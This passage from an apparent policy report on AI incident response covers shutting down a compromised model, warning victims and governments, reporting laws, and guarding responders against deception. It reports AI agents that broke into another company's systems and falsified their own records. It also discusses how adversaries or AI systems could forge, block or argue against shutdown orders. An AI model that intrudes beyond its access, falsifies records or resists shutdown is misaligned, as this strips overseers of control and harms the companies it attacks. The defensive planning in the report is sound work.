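The cloud provider is another shared dependency. If a developer has its provider close the account that runs a dangerous model, the responders also lose any chat, paging and log-search tools that run in that account. Buying the chat service from another company helps only if the service would keep working after the account closes. To survive a failure of the provider itself, the service also has to run on a different cloud.

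Revoking credentials can lock out the responders too. A company that does not know which accounts an agent controls may have to disable every account, including those its engineers need to stop the model. A network failure can also disable a building's barriers and gates, as it did at the Copenhagen office.

### Stopping a model that the security team needs

Suppose a developer's security team uses the company's own model to sort alerts. About 100 alerts arrive each hour. The model dismisses 95 and passes 5 to two analysts, who can each check 3 an hour. At 2 a.m., the rest of the team discovers that agents running on the same model are breaking into the company's systems, and that the number of affected systems is doubling every hour. Connecting and testing a substitute model would take four hours. A substitute prepared in advance would start in ten minutes but would be slightly worse, passing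 10 alerts an hour to the analysts.

| Decision at 2 a.m. | Affected systems at 6 a.m. | Alerts still unchecked at 6 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model running until a new substitute is ready | 16 times as many | None, if the model's sorting is reliable |
| Stop the model at once, with no substitute | No increase, if the shutdown works | 376 of 400 |
| Stop the model at once and start the prepared substitute | No increase, if the shutdown works | 16 of the 40 passed to the analysts |

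Even without a prepared substitute, the company should probably stop the model at once. Analysts can check the remaining alerts later, whereas waiting lets the agents into many more systems. But one of those 376 unchecked alerts may be the only sign that a copy of the model is still running. With the substitute, if someone has the phone numbers of two more analysts, the company could keep up by calling them in.

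If the company stopped every copy except the one that sorts alerts, the analysts' workload would stay low, but the remaining copy might dismiss alerts about agents running on the same model because it shares their blind spot or has the same fault. It would also still have access to the security team's records.

Before an incident, the company therefore needs to arrange:

- a substitute model that the security team has tested on its own alerts, with separate credentials and outside the cloud account that responders may have to close
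- a list of all the tools for security, paging, chat and logging in that use the company's model, including tools from suppliers
- emergency accounts for a few responders, with the keys in a safe, that keep working when the company disables all other accounts
- a telephone bridge and messaging accounts that the company's AI systems cannot read
- a printed contact list that includes the cloud provider's emergency line and says who may order the shutdown, who carries it out and who replaces them
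- offline copies of the shutdown instructions, the map of the network and the index of backups
- extra analysts on call, and a rule for which alerts they check first if no model is available.

Maersk had no plan in 2017 for losing all its technology. It now has one plan for keeping the business running and a separate plan for restoring its systems, Banks said, so whoever writes the first plan has to assume that no computers work. An AI developer could similarly assume that no AI model is available when it plans for the first hours of an incident, because a substitute model might fail or share the original's weakness.

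## Warning other companies and governments in time

A company whose staff can all reach one another may still need to reach outsiders, because the people in danger or able to stop the harm work elsewhere. Early on 28 September 2003, Swiss grid operators faced a fault whose quickest remedy was in Italy. They telephoned Rome with about six minutes left, but almost all of Italy lost power.

### The call to Rome

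At 03:01, current jumped from a Swiss high-voltage line to a tree, and the line disconnected. Its load moved to other lines, leaving the nearest one at about 110 per cent of its rated load. An overloaded line heats up and sags towards the trees below. The *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), from UCTE, the association of European grid operators, calculated that this second line could bear the overload for about 15 minutes.

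ETRANS, which coordinated the Swiss grid, had one operator on shift. It spent the first nine minutes trying to reconnect the failed line and taking measures inside Switzerland. At 03:10:47 ETRANS telephoned GRTN, the Italian grid operator, and asked it to cut imports by 300 megawatts. The cut took effect at 03:21 but did not remove the overload. At 03:25 the second line also touched a tree and failed. Within seconds the remaining lines into Italy disconnected automatically, and the country lost about a quarter of its supply. The Italian grid collapsed two and a half minutes later.

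ETRANS's checklist for the loss of the first line required the operator to tell GRTN about the failure, ask it to stop its pumps and raise generation, and confirm the request by fax. Italy was using about 3,500 megawatts to pump water into reservoirs, almost twelve times the reduction ETRANS asked for, and GRTN could have stopped the pumps in about five minutes. A request to stop them could have taken effect with a minute to spare, but the request ETRANS actually made took effect about four minutes late.

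The two companies agree on the 300-megawatt figure but on little else about the call. ETRANS says it reported the failed line and the overload, while GRTN says it heard only the request. Neither gave the investigators a recording, and the ETRANS log lists no fax to Rome until 04:34, an hour after the blackout.

The Swiss Federal Office of Energy's *SFOE report underscores need for binding electricity trading regulations throughout Europe* blames Italy for reacting too slowly, but the evidence better fits UCTE's explanation that the operators did not realise how urgent the situation was. Italy was importing up to 300 megawatts more than agreed, so the request could have sounded like a reminder to keep to the schedule. Ten minutes was slow if GRTN knew that a line was about to fail, but the Swiss operators could not have passed on the 15-minute limit because they did not know about it.

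A useful warning includes what happened, how long the receiver has to act, what the sender wants the receiver to do and how to confirm the warning. The table compares the call to Rome with a warning that an AI developer might send to a company whose systems its agents have entered.

| Part of the warning | The call to Rome | A developer's warning |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The companies disagree about whether ETRANS mentioned the failed line | "Our agents have used these four passwords to enter your systems since 04:38 UTC." |
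| Time left | Missing, because the caller did not know it | "They may gain administrator rights within hours." |
| What the sender asks | Too little: 300 megawatts instead of stopping the pumps | "Cancel the passwords, block these addresses and keep your logs." |
| How to confirm | No fax before the blackout | "Call our duty engineer on the number you already hold, and again when you have finished." |

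After the same two lines failed together in September 2000, Switzerland, France and Italy adopted a written procedure for exchanging faxes in such an emergency, but ETRANS sent none before the 2003 blackout and did not call France. UCTE recommended making emergency procedures between grid operators mandatory, training staff in them jointly and evaluating them regularly. ETRANS and GRTN also began to train each other's operators and share more live data, which makes a warning less dependent on one person's choice of words.

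### The duties to report an AI incident

Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents to a government. The table covers those that apply to the most capable general-purpose models. The California column is based on AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York column on the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

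| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act | EU code of practice for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones | Providers that have signed the code's safety chapter |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same as under the Act |
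| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline | No separate deadline |
| What counts | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | The same, with cybersecurity breaches listed separately |
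| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |

When each deadline starts matters as much as its length. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can also begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by putting off a formal finding. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the New York law covers only models developed or operated at least partly in that state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

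California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, but it did not cover the intrusion (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The agents caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to a billion dollars of damage. The one category of incident that requires no physical harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. New York copied these definitions, so its shorter deadline would probably not have applied to the intrusion either.

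The European code comes closer, because it lists cyberattacks. But the EU Act covers models on the EU market, and most of the July agents ran on an unreleased model. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### Telling a regulator and warning a victim

A report lets a regulator investigate, enforce the law and look for patterns across companies, but neither state law requires a developer to warn the companies its model is attacking. A warning would let those companies cancel a password before an intruder uses it.

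California's emergency office may pass a report to state agencies or the federal government, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. It has no duty to alert a victim. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and other companies will see only anonymised summaries, which begin in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Data breach laws require notices to people whose data has leaked, but that duty generally falls on the organisation that lost the data. In the July breach, that organisation was Hugging Face, which did not yet know whose agents had broken in.

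The reporting deadlines are also long compared with the intrusion. The first confirmed compromise and the last action that Hugging Face reconstructed were 57 hours and 36 minutes apart. The table shows when each deadline would have expired if the law had covered the events, depending on which event triggered it.

| Deadline | Clock starts with OpenAI's alert of 27 June | Clock starts when OpenAI recognises the link to Hugging Face, 20 July |
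|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 28 June | 21 July |
| 72 hours | 30 June | 23 July |
| 5 days | 2 July | 25 July |
| 15 days | 12 July | 4 August |

If the clock had started on 20 July, no deadline would have helped Hugging Face, since the attack had ended a week earlier. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July anyway, as fast as the strictest rule would have required. If the clock had started on 27 June, a 72-hour deadline would have produced a report 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face, and a 15-day deadline would have produced one a day after. Shorter deadlines therefore help mainly if the law also covers near misses, such as agents taking over a service inside their developer's own network.

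If developers also had to report near misses, many more reports would come in, most of them about harmless events, and a state office with a few staff could not read them all within hours. Legislators could ask for two documents instead of one. The developer would send a few lines at once to anyone it knows to be at risk, with a copy to the regulator, and a full report weeks later. Both state laws already let a developer amend its first report.

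The short notice also needs to reach someone who will read it promptly, and a message to a general mailbox like the one OpenAI used in Australia might not be read promptly. Each company and agency could publish a contact for AI incidents that someone answers at any hour.

### Warnings between companies

Direct lines between companies become unmanageable as more companies join. Connecting each of ten developers to every other takes 45 lines (10 × 9 / 2), and connecting a group of 50 developers, cloud providers and large customers takes 1,225. A shared desk that receives and forwards warnings needs only one line to each member. But the desk adds a step and can fail, so companies that depend heavily on each other, such as a developer and its cloud provider, also need a direct line.

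Companies have promised little so far, as two agreements from the autumn of 2026 show. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI.) Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January. An auditor may notice that a developer has no plan for warning others, but these steps do not create a channel for such warnings.

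The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November promises shared alerts about serious incidents. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that it sets no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so an alert shared among the signatories could fail to reach some of the largest developers.

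Mengesha proposes that companies exchange plans before they have an incident to report. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file "if-then" plans with a public registry. Each plan would name the threshold for acting, the action and the resources set aside for it. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and the registry would compare the plans for gaps and conflicts.

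Suppose one developer plans to stop its model if agents escape, and to send its customers to a second developer. The second developer plans to accept no new customers during an incident elsewhere, because it fears overload or infection. Each plan is sensible on its own, but together they would leave a hospital that relies on the first developer without a model. If the companies compared their plans in advance, they would discover this before an emergency.

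As evidence, Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to pay jointly to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the danger began, even among people who wanted to cooperate. Exchanging plans would reduce each company's doubts about what others will do, but companies still would not know where the danger begins, so the experiments support only part of the proposal.

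Plans can also be empty, so Mengesha suggests that companies post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own threshold was met. Good plans would also earn benefits, such as access to public computing. But companies could respond to the bond by setting thresholds too high ever to be met, so the registry would have to judge the thresholds as well as check that companies keep to them.

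### Why companies keep quiet

A company's warning can be used as evidence against it. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion, alleging that poor safeguards had led to it. A company's lawyers may now want to review every sentence of a warning before it is sent, and that could take longer than the attack.

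Legislators could bar courts from treating a prompt warning as an admission of fault, while leaving the company liable for whatever caused the incident. The grid operators attempted something similar in 2004, when UCTE's report opened with a notice that nobody may use it in court as evidence of misconduct or liability. A private association can't bind a court, so AI companies would need a law. A company that stays silent also takes a legal risk, since a victim can argue that an earlier warning would have prevented most of the damage.

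Secrecy is a weak excuse for delaying a first warning. Hugging Face needed to know which credentials the agents held and which addresses they used, but not the model's design or the contents of the test. Later investigations do need confidential material. UCTE's committee kept the operators' data in a store that only committee members could use. Experts from countries not involved in the blackout decided unanimously which facts the report had to include, so an operator could not keep an embarrassing fact out by calling it confidential.

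Competition law forbids rivals to coordinate prices or output, and a joint decision to pause a product can look like a decision to restrict output. Sharing a list of stolen passwords does not raise this problem. In 2014 the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, and in 2015 Congress explicitly protected such sharing. But Congress let that protection lapse for several weeks in 2025, and the protection covered cyber threats, which may not include every way an AI model can misbehave.

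Sharing Mengesha's response plans is harder to defend under competition law, because the plans may contain promises about when a company will withdraw a model. Filing them with a public authority that shows each company only the parts it needs would be safer than sharing them at a meeting of rivals. It would help more if the competition authorities told companies in writing, before an incident, which exchanges of information they accept.

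The hardest obstacle to remove is commercial. A developer that warns its rivals reveals what its model can do and where its controls failed, while much of the benefit goes to others. Mengesha adds that vague plans give a company more freedom in dealing with regulators and competitors. Companies are therefore likely to volunteer the least when their information is most valuable. A law requiring every large developer to share warnings removes much of the competitive disadvantage of doing so.

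### The line between Washington and Beijing

Governments have the same problem with higher stakes, because a warning about an escaped agent can look like a cover story for an attack. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The two governments had held no such talks since May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

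In September, US officials announced plans for an AI incident line with China shortly before the two presidents met in Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In early October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the notification process as a proposal that assumed Beijing would agree (The News International, *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*, 2026). The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. These accounts don't specify who would answer a call, at what hours, or which incidents would justify one, so it would be unwise to plan a response that relies on the line.

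Older hotlines give some idea of whether anyone would pick up.

| Line | Set up | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow | 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis | The two governments used it dozens of times |
| Washington–Beijing, for leaders | Announced in April 1998 | American calls went unanswered after the US bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001 |
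| US–China Defense Telephone Link | 2008 | Needs 48 hours' notice; China left it dormant during crises in 2022 and 2023 |

The Moscow record comes from *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks. The account of the unanswered calls comes from *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposal by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh. The notice period alone would make the defence line useless for an event as fast as the July intrusion.

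In both the 1999 and 2001 failures, China considered itself the injured party, and refusing to talk was a way to show anger. Crisis Group judges that the lines and regular defence talks have still contributed to stability, but that the two countries have unequal interests in reducing risk. Washington wants safer encounters at sea and in the air near China, while Beijing may prefer American crews to feel some danger there.

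The United States and China have more equal interests if criminals steal a model's weights or an AI agent attacks companies in both countries. Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to such shared dangers and keep accusations against either government out of it. That probably makes an answer more likely, but it leaves out the most dangerous call. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, the US government would have to report an accident that the Chinese government had good reason to suspect was deliberate.

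Elmgren and Koh also want civilian agencies to run the line and use it routinely. On the American side, the State Department could lead, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. Regular minor messages would show both sides that the line works and give operators practice, making them less likely to misread a serious warning.

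Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also propose standing talks, modelled on the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. The talks would settle definitions and review incidents afterwards. A weakness of this model is that a political dispute can end the talks. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives.

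Governments can use a direct line to share only what they know. If American developers have 15 days to report, Washington could learn of an escaped agent after Beijing does. Elmgren and Koh concede that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but argue that waiting for it to mature would take too long. A caller also needs a second route. If nobody answers within, say, 15 minutes, the duty officer could send the same message through the embassy and through technical experts who already know their counterparts. Chatham House says such contacts between experts helped the response to the WannaCry attack because the experts could work outside ordinary diplomacy.

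Chatham House also recommends drafting international agreements before a crisis creates the will to sign them. Its precedent is an American-led amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases that warm the climate. A full draft existed years before countries adopted it in Kigali in 2016. A draft AI agreement would set the scope and main duties in advance, leave some parts adjustable to the crisis, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement.

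Governments must approve even a finished draft, which takes far longer than an AI agent needs to cross a network. For the first hour, officials need a one-page notice in English and Chinese, with agreed terms and blanks for the affected systems, the time left and the action requested. Technical staff on both sides could agree on that page without a treaty.

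## Keeping deception out of the response

A warning that reaches the right person in time can still be false. Adversarial confusion is false or ambiguous information that an adversary plants or exploits to mislead the people responding to a crisis. An adversary may disguise the cause of a real event, invent an event, pose as someone in authority, or block true reports.

### A false cause: NotPetya

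The computers that NotPetya disabled in June 2017 displayed a demand for bitcoin, so the attack looked like ransomware, in which the victim pays for a key to unlock their files. *Petya Ransomware*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains why payment was pointless. The identification code that NotPetya gave each victim had no apparent connection to the key that had scrambled the files, so the attackers probably could not have restored them. An email provider had also closed the address that the attackers used to confirm payments. CISA concluded that NotPetya behaved "more like destructive malware rather than ransomware", but kept the word "ransomware" in the alert's title.

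The disguise mattered most in the first hours. A company that expects to buy back files that are permanently gone may spend that time discussing the payment instead of looking for backups.

Establishing who was responsible took much longer. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military on 15 February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* said the attack had "masqueraded as a criminal enterprise" when its main purpose was to disrupt. Russia denied responsibility and noted that the worm had also infected Russian computers, according to Fortune (2018). Those infections are weak evidence of innocence, because NotPetya spread indiscriminately. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80 per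 cent of the damage was in Ukraine.

Maersk could disconnect its computers without knowing who wrote NotPetya. In an AI incident, identifying the source can be more urgent, because the developer or deployer may be able to stop the system. If Hugging Face had known in July 2026 that the intruders were OpenAI's agents, it could have asked OpenAI to shut them down.

### A false event: the hacked Associated Press account

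At 1:07 p.m. Washington time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, to falsely report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Agency staff disclosed the hack within 10 minutes. Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes, when the tweet had about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013).

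*Hackers send fake market-moving AP tweet on White House explosions* (Selyukh, 2013) reported that share prices plunged within three minutes of the fake tweet. The fall briefly wiped $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500. Some traders attributed both the fall and the quick recovery to automated trading.

The denial was quick but came too late for anyone who had sold at the bottom. A trader who waited five minutes for confirmation would have avoided that loss. But if the report had been true, that trader would have sold after everyone else, at a lower price. People who compete on speed therefore have a reason to act on unconfirmed news, and an adversary can exploit that.

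### A blocked channel: the Ukrainian power companies

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three regional power companies in Ukraine and began cutting off customers, all within 30 minutes. About 225,000 lost power. The attackers also flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

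The calls deprived the company of information about where its customers had no electricity, though they did not cause the power cuts. Early reports also understated the attack, putting the number of affected customers at about 80,000 based on an update from only one of the three companies. Staff began operating equipment manually, and power returned within several hours.

An AI agent could block a channel more subtly by sending a security team thousands of plausible alerts, each worded differently to get past a filter for duplicates. Staff might then miss the one genuine alert.

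### A false person: the imitation secretary of state

In mid-June 2025, someone created an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. The impostor sent text messages and AI-generated voice messages to at least five people, including three foreign ministers, according to Bloomberg's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025). The State Department warned all its embassies and consulates on 3 July. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) cites an official who said the attempts had failed and were "not very sophisticated".

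An earlier impostor had posed as Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, apparently after getting into the contact list on her personal phone. Some recipients heard a voice that sounded like hers, but the calls did not come from her number, so anyone who checked would have had reason for suspicion.

Impersonation is a particular danger for teams that improvise a new channel, as Maersk and the English health service did with WhatsApp in 2017. People expect messages from unfamiliar private numbers in the first minutes of an emergency, so a stranger who claims to be the head of security may not stand out. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*, a December 2025 notice, says impostors often ask a target to move to an encrypted app almost immediately, but any genuine plan for an out-of-band channel involves the same request.

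In July 2026 the FBI reported that scammers had copied its website for internet crime complaints and advertised the copy with an AI-generated video of a senior FBI official. A company that looks up an emergency contact number during an AI incident could likewise find a fake one, so it should get the number beforehand.

The table shows how each deception might appear in an AI incident.

| Deception | Example | First check |
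|---|---|---|
| False cause | An escaped agent's intrusion looks like the work of a criminal gang | Ask developers whether they are running agents that could have reached the system |
| False event | A forged alert reports that a model has copied itself to outside computers | Ask the cloud provider for its own record of outgoing traffic |
| Blocked channel | Trivial alerts bury a genuine one | Use a reserved number that only a few people know |
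| False person | A cloned voice tells engineers to cancel a shutdown | Call the person back on the number in the printed list |

### Confusion without a deceiver: the outages of November 2026

Responders can also be confused when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists a series of technical failures that hit large American organisations between 11 and 17 November 2026, with the explanations available.

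| Date | Organisation | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other office services worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the country, for over four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departures | A system outage |
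| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | Music, app and support services | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins to its website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | A network for classified messages | Maintenance, after which some systems did not restart |

Many people suspected a coordinated attack or a fault in AI systems. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of an attack or of any link between the failures, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. But AI played an indirect part in at least one failure. It had helped find flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and the director of national intelligence said the National Security Agency's network failed after staff installed the fixes.

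These statements did not convince everyone. The activist Laura Loomer accused the government of lying about a coordinated attack but offered no evidence (Matthews, 2026, *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages*). Shoppers stocked up on essentials, and rumours of a coming blackout spread online (Tangermann, 2026, *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing*). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said it was 98 per cent certain that a cyberattack was not to blame, but listeners could not tell whether this figure applied to each failure or to all of them together.

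The suspicion was not absurd, because seven failures in a week seems too many for chance, but how unusual that is depends on the normal rate. If failures of this size happen independently and three a week is normal, a week with seven or more will occur once or twice a year. If one a week is normal, such a week will occur about once in 230 years. An agency that already keeps a count can check at once whether seven is unusual. Even an unusually high count would not prove an attack, because many organisations were hurrying to install repairs at the same time, which can itself cause failures, and journalists report failures they would normally ignore once people are worried.

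Real attacks were also under way. Attackers had inserted malicious code into scripts from Optimizely, a company whose software runs on many large websites, and researchers found the code in scripts associated with 178 organisations. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that someone had also breached an unclassified system at the CIA. Neither case shows that an attack caused the outages, but a general assurance that nothing hostile was happening would be hard to defend.

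Officials could have given a separate account of each failure, saying what they had established, what they did not know and when they would next report. This would also have made the confusion harder to exploit. During such a week, an attacker could send hospitals malicious software disguised as an emergency repair, and many recipients would be expecting a repair.

### What AI adds

AI makes impersonation easier and more convincing, and an AI system may also be able to argue its case well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive AI is in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

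In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it in writing with an AI model or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, the debaters' partners moved 8.3 points towards the proposal, and the AI models' partners moved 4.6 points further.

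The advantage extended to decisions about money. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI model raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI models seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Participants were also poor at recognising false claims. Whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

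Most of the effect disappeared within five to ten months, but an incident may last only a few hours. The experiments involved volunteers discussing public policy or charity with strangers, so they do not show how often an AI system could talk a trained engineer out of a shutdown. They do suggest that responders should not judge an explanation by how convincing it sounds. A team could require every status report to fit in five lines and include facts that someone can check elsewhere. The length limit would remove the advantage an AI system gets from writing more, though the slowed-down AI models were still as persuasive as the trained debaters.

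Investigators also cannot take an AI system's own records on trust, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified theirs in July.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence against an impersonator is to hang up and call back on a number from the printed contact list. This checks the telephone line instead of the voice, because the FBI warns that a cloned voice can sound almost identical to the real one. The FBI also suggests agreeing on a secret word, although a team has to change the word if an AI agent may have read it. Calling back takes a few minutes, longer if the person is asleep, and fails if an adversary has flooded the line with calls. Each key person therefore needs a second number on a different network.

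Drastic orders, such as shutting down a service that hospitals use, should need approval from two people. Suppose a forged order would fool each of them 20 per cent of the time, and each answers the phone within five minutes 90 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Forged order succeeds | Genuine order approved within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person approves | 20% | 90% |
| Both of two people approve | 4% | 81% |
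| Any two of three people approve | 10% | 97% |

Requiring any two of three approvers gives an adversary one more person to try to deceive, but it is far less likely to delay a genuine order. These figures hold only if the approvers judge the order separately. If both approvers look at the same forged dashboard, the second adds almost no protection. One approver should therefore check with the person who gave the order while the other checks the evidence for it.

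That evidence should come from sensors the AI system can't write to, even if it can read them. Suppose a developer's dashboard shows that a model has stopped. An electricity meter on the model's machines, or the cloud provider's count of outgoing traffic, can confirm this without relying on the developer's software. These checks need separate equipment and staff who know how to read it. They also give little detail. A meter can show that the machines are still busy, but not whether they are running the dangerous model or another customer's work.

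Digital signatures reveal later changes to records. The machine that writes the log uses a secret key to calculate a signature for each entry, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If someone changes the entry, the check fails. The secret key has to stay out of the agents' reach, because anyone who steals it could sign forged entries. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored secrets, so a signing key kept among them would have been useless. Someone also has to replace old keys and check the signatures.

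A signature can prove which agent made a claim, but not that the claim is true. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes a group of agents whose message board let any of them post under any name, and one noted that it had "accidentally impersonated" another. About 19 agents then published keys, and agents posted several hundred signed messages, though they did not check signatures consistently. But many of them shared a false belief that a scorer would read their transcripts to see whether they had solved the test legitimately. The belief came from a document, and agents repeated it to one another.

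### Why two reports can count as one

Responders can make the same mistake when they count confirmations. In 2013 the false post appeared on Twitter and also on the Bloomberg terminals that many traders use, because Bloomberg had begun to include tweets earlier that year. A trader who saw the post in both places, along with its 4,000 retweets, still had only one report, from one hacked account.

Counting a repeated report as new evidence can change a decision. Suppose responders think there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has escaped, which is odds of 1 to 19. They then receive a report that is eight times as likely if the model has escaped as if it hasn't. The odds become 8 to 19, or about 30 per cent. A second, independent report of the same quality raises them to 64 to 19, or about 77 per cent. But if the second report merely repeats the first, the chance is still about 30 per cent.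 A team that shuts down a service when the chance of escape is above 50 per cent would do so by mistake if it counted the copy.

Responders to an AI incident can easily mistake copies of one warning for separate warnings. For example, a monitoring model might read an agent's transcript and raise an alert, a dashboard might display the alert, and a second AI model might summarise the dashboard in an email to the manager. The manager appears to have three warnings, but all of them depend on the transcript, which the agent may have altered.

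The response team should ask every person or system that reports something where the information came from. If two reports lead back to the same transcript, the team should count them as one and look for evidence from elsewhere, such as a victim's login records. Tracing sources takes time, particularly if a source is confidential. A team can save some time by listing in advance which of its alarms share the same data.

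### What a five-minute check is worth

If harm doubles every 30 minutes, a five-minute check lets it grow by about 12 per cent (2^(5/30) = 1.12). The check is worthwhile if the needless shutdowns it prevents would do more damage than the delay.

Suppose the harm would be €1 million if responders shut the system down at once, a needless shutdown costs €2 million, and the check always gives the right answer. The check then adds about €120,000 of harm if the alarm is real and saves €2 million if the alarm is false. Responders should weight each amount by its probability. The table shows the result for different growth rates.

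| Harm doubles every | Extra harm from a five-minute check | Shut down without checking if the chance of a real alarm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 12% | 94% |
| 10 minutes | 41% | 83% |
| 5 minutes | 100% | 67% |
| 2 minutes | 466% | 30% |

At the slowest rate, responders should check before acting unless they are almost certain, but at the fastest they should often act first. A less reliable check is less useful, so if it catches only half of the false alarms, the 94 per cent in the first row falls to 89 per cent.

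Checks also tend to overrun. If the person does not answer and the team keeps trying for an hour, harm that doubles every 30 minutes will quadruple. The plan should set a time limit for the check and specify what happens when it expires. The team can also limit harm during the check by holding the agents' payments, messages and commands at a gateway. If the order turns out to be false, staff can release the held actions, and most customers will have noticed only a short delay.

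### Provoking a shutdown or preventing one

An adversary may want to cause an unnecessary shutdown. A criminal could get the AI model that sorts a hospital's security alerts shut down, then break in while staff check the alerts by hand. A speculator could bet that a shutdown will lower the developer's share price. Clear shutdown triggers help responders act quickly, but they also show an adversary which evidence to forge. If a plan requires a shutdown whenever a model sends data to an unknown address, someone with access to the network could fake that traffic.

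Other adversaries, who want to prevent a shutdown, could pose as a manager and claim that the strange activity is an authorised test. This would be especially plausible in a company that runs many such tests. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff judged, without anyone deceiving them, that the agents' activity was no reason to stop the evaluation. An adversary could also raise false alarms for weeks so that engineers would dismiss the real one.

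An adversary can exploit whichever rule applies when a call to confirm a shutdown order goes unanswered. Flooding the telephone lines is enough to prevent a shutdown if the rule is to continue as normal. If the rule is to shut everything down, an adversary can cause a needless shutdown by forging an order and then flooding the lines.

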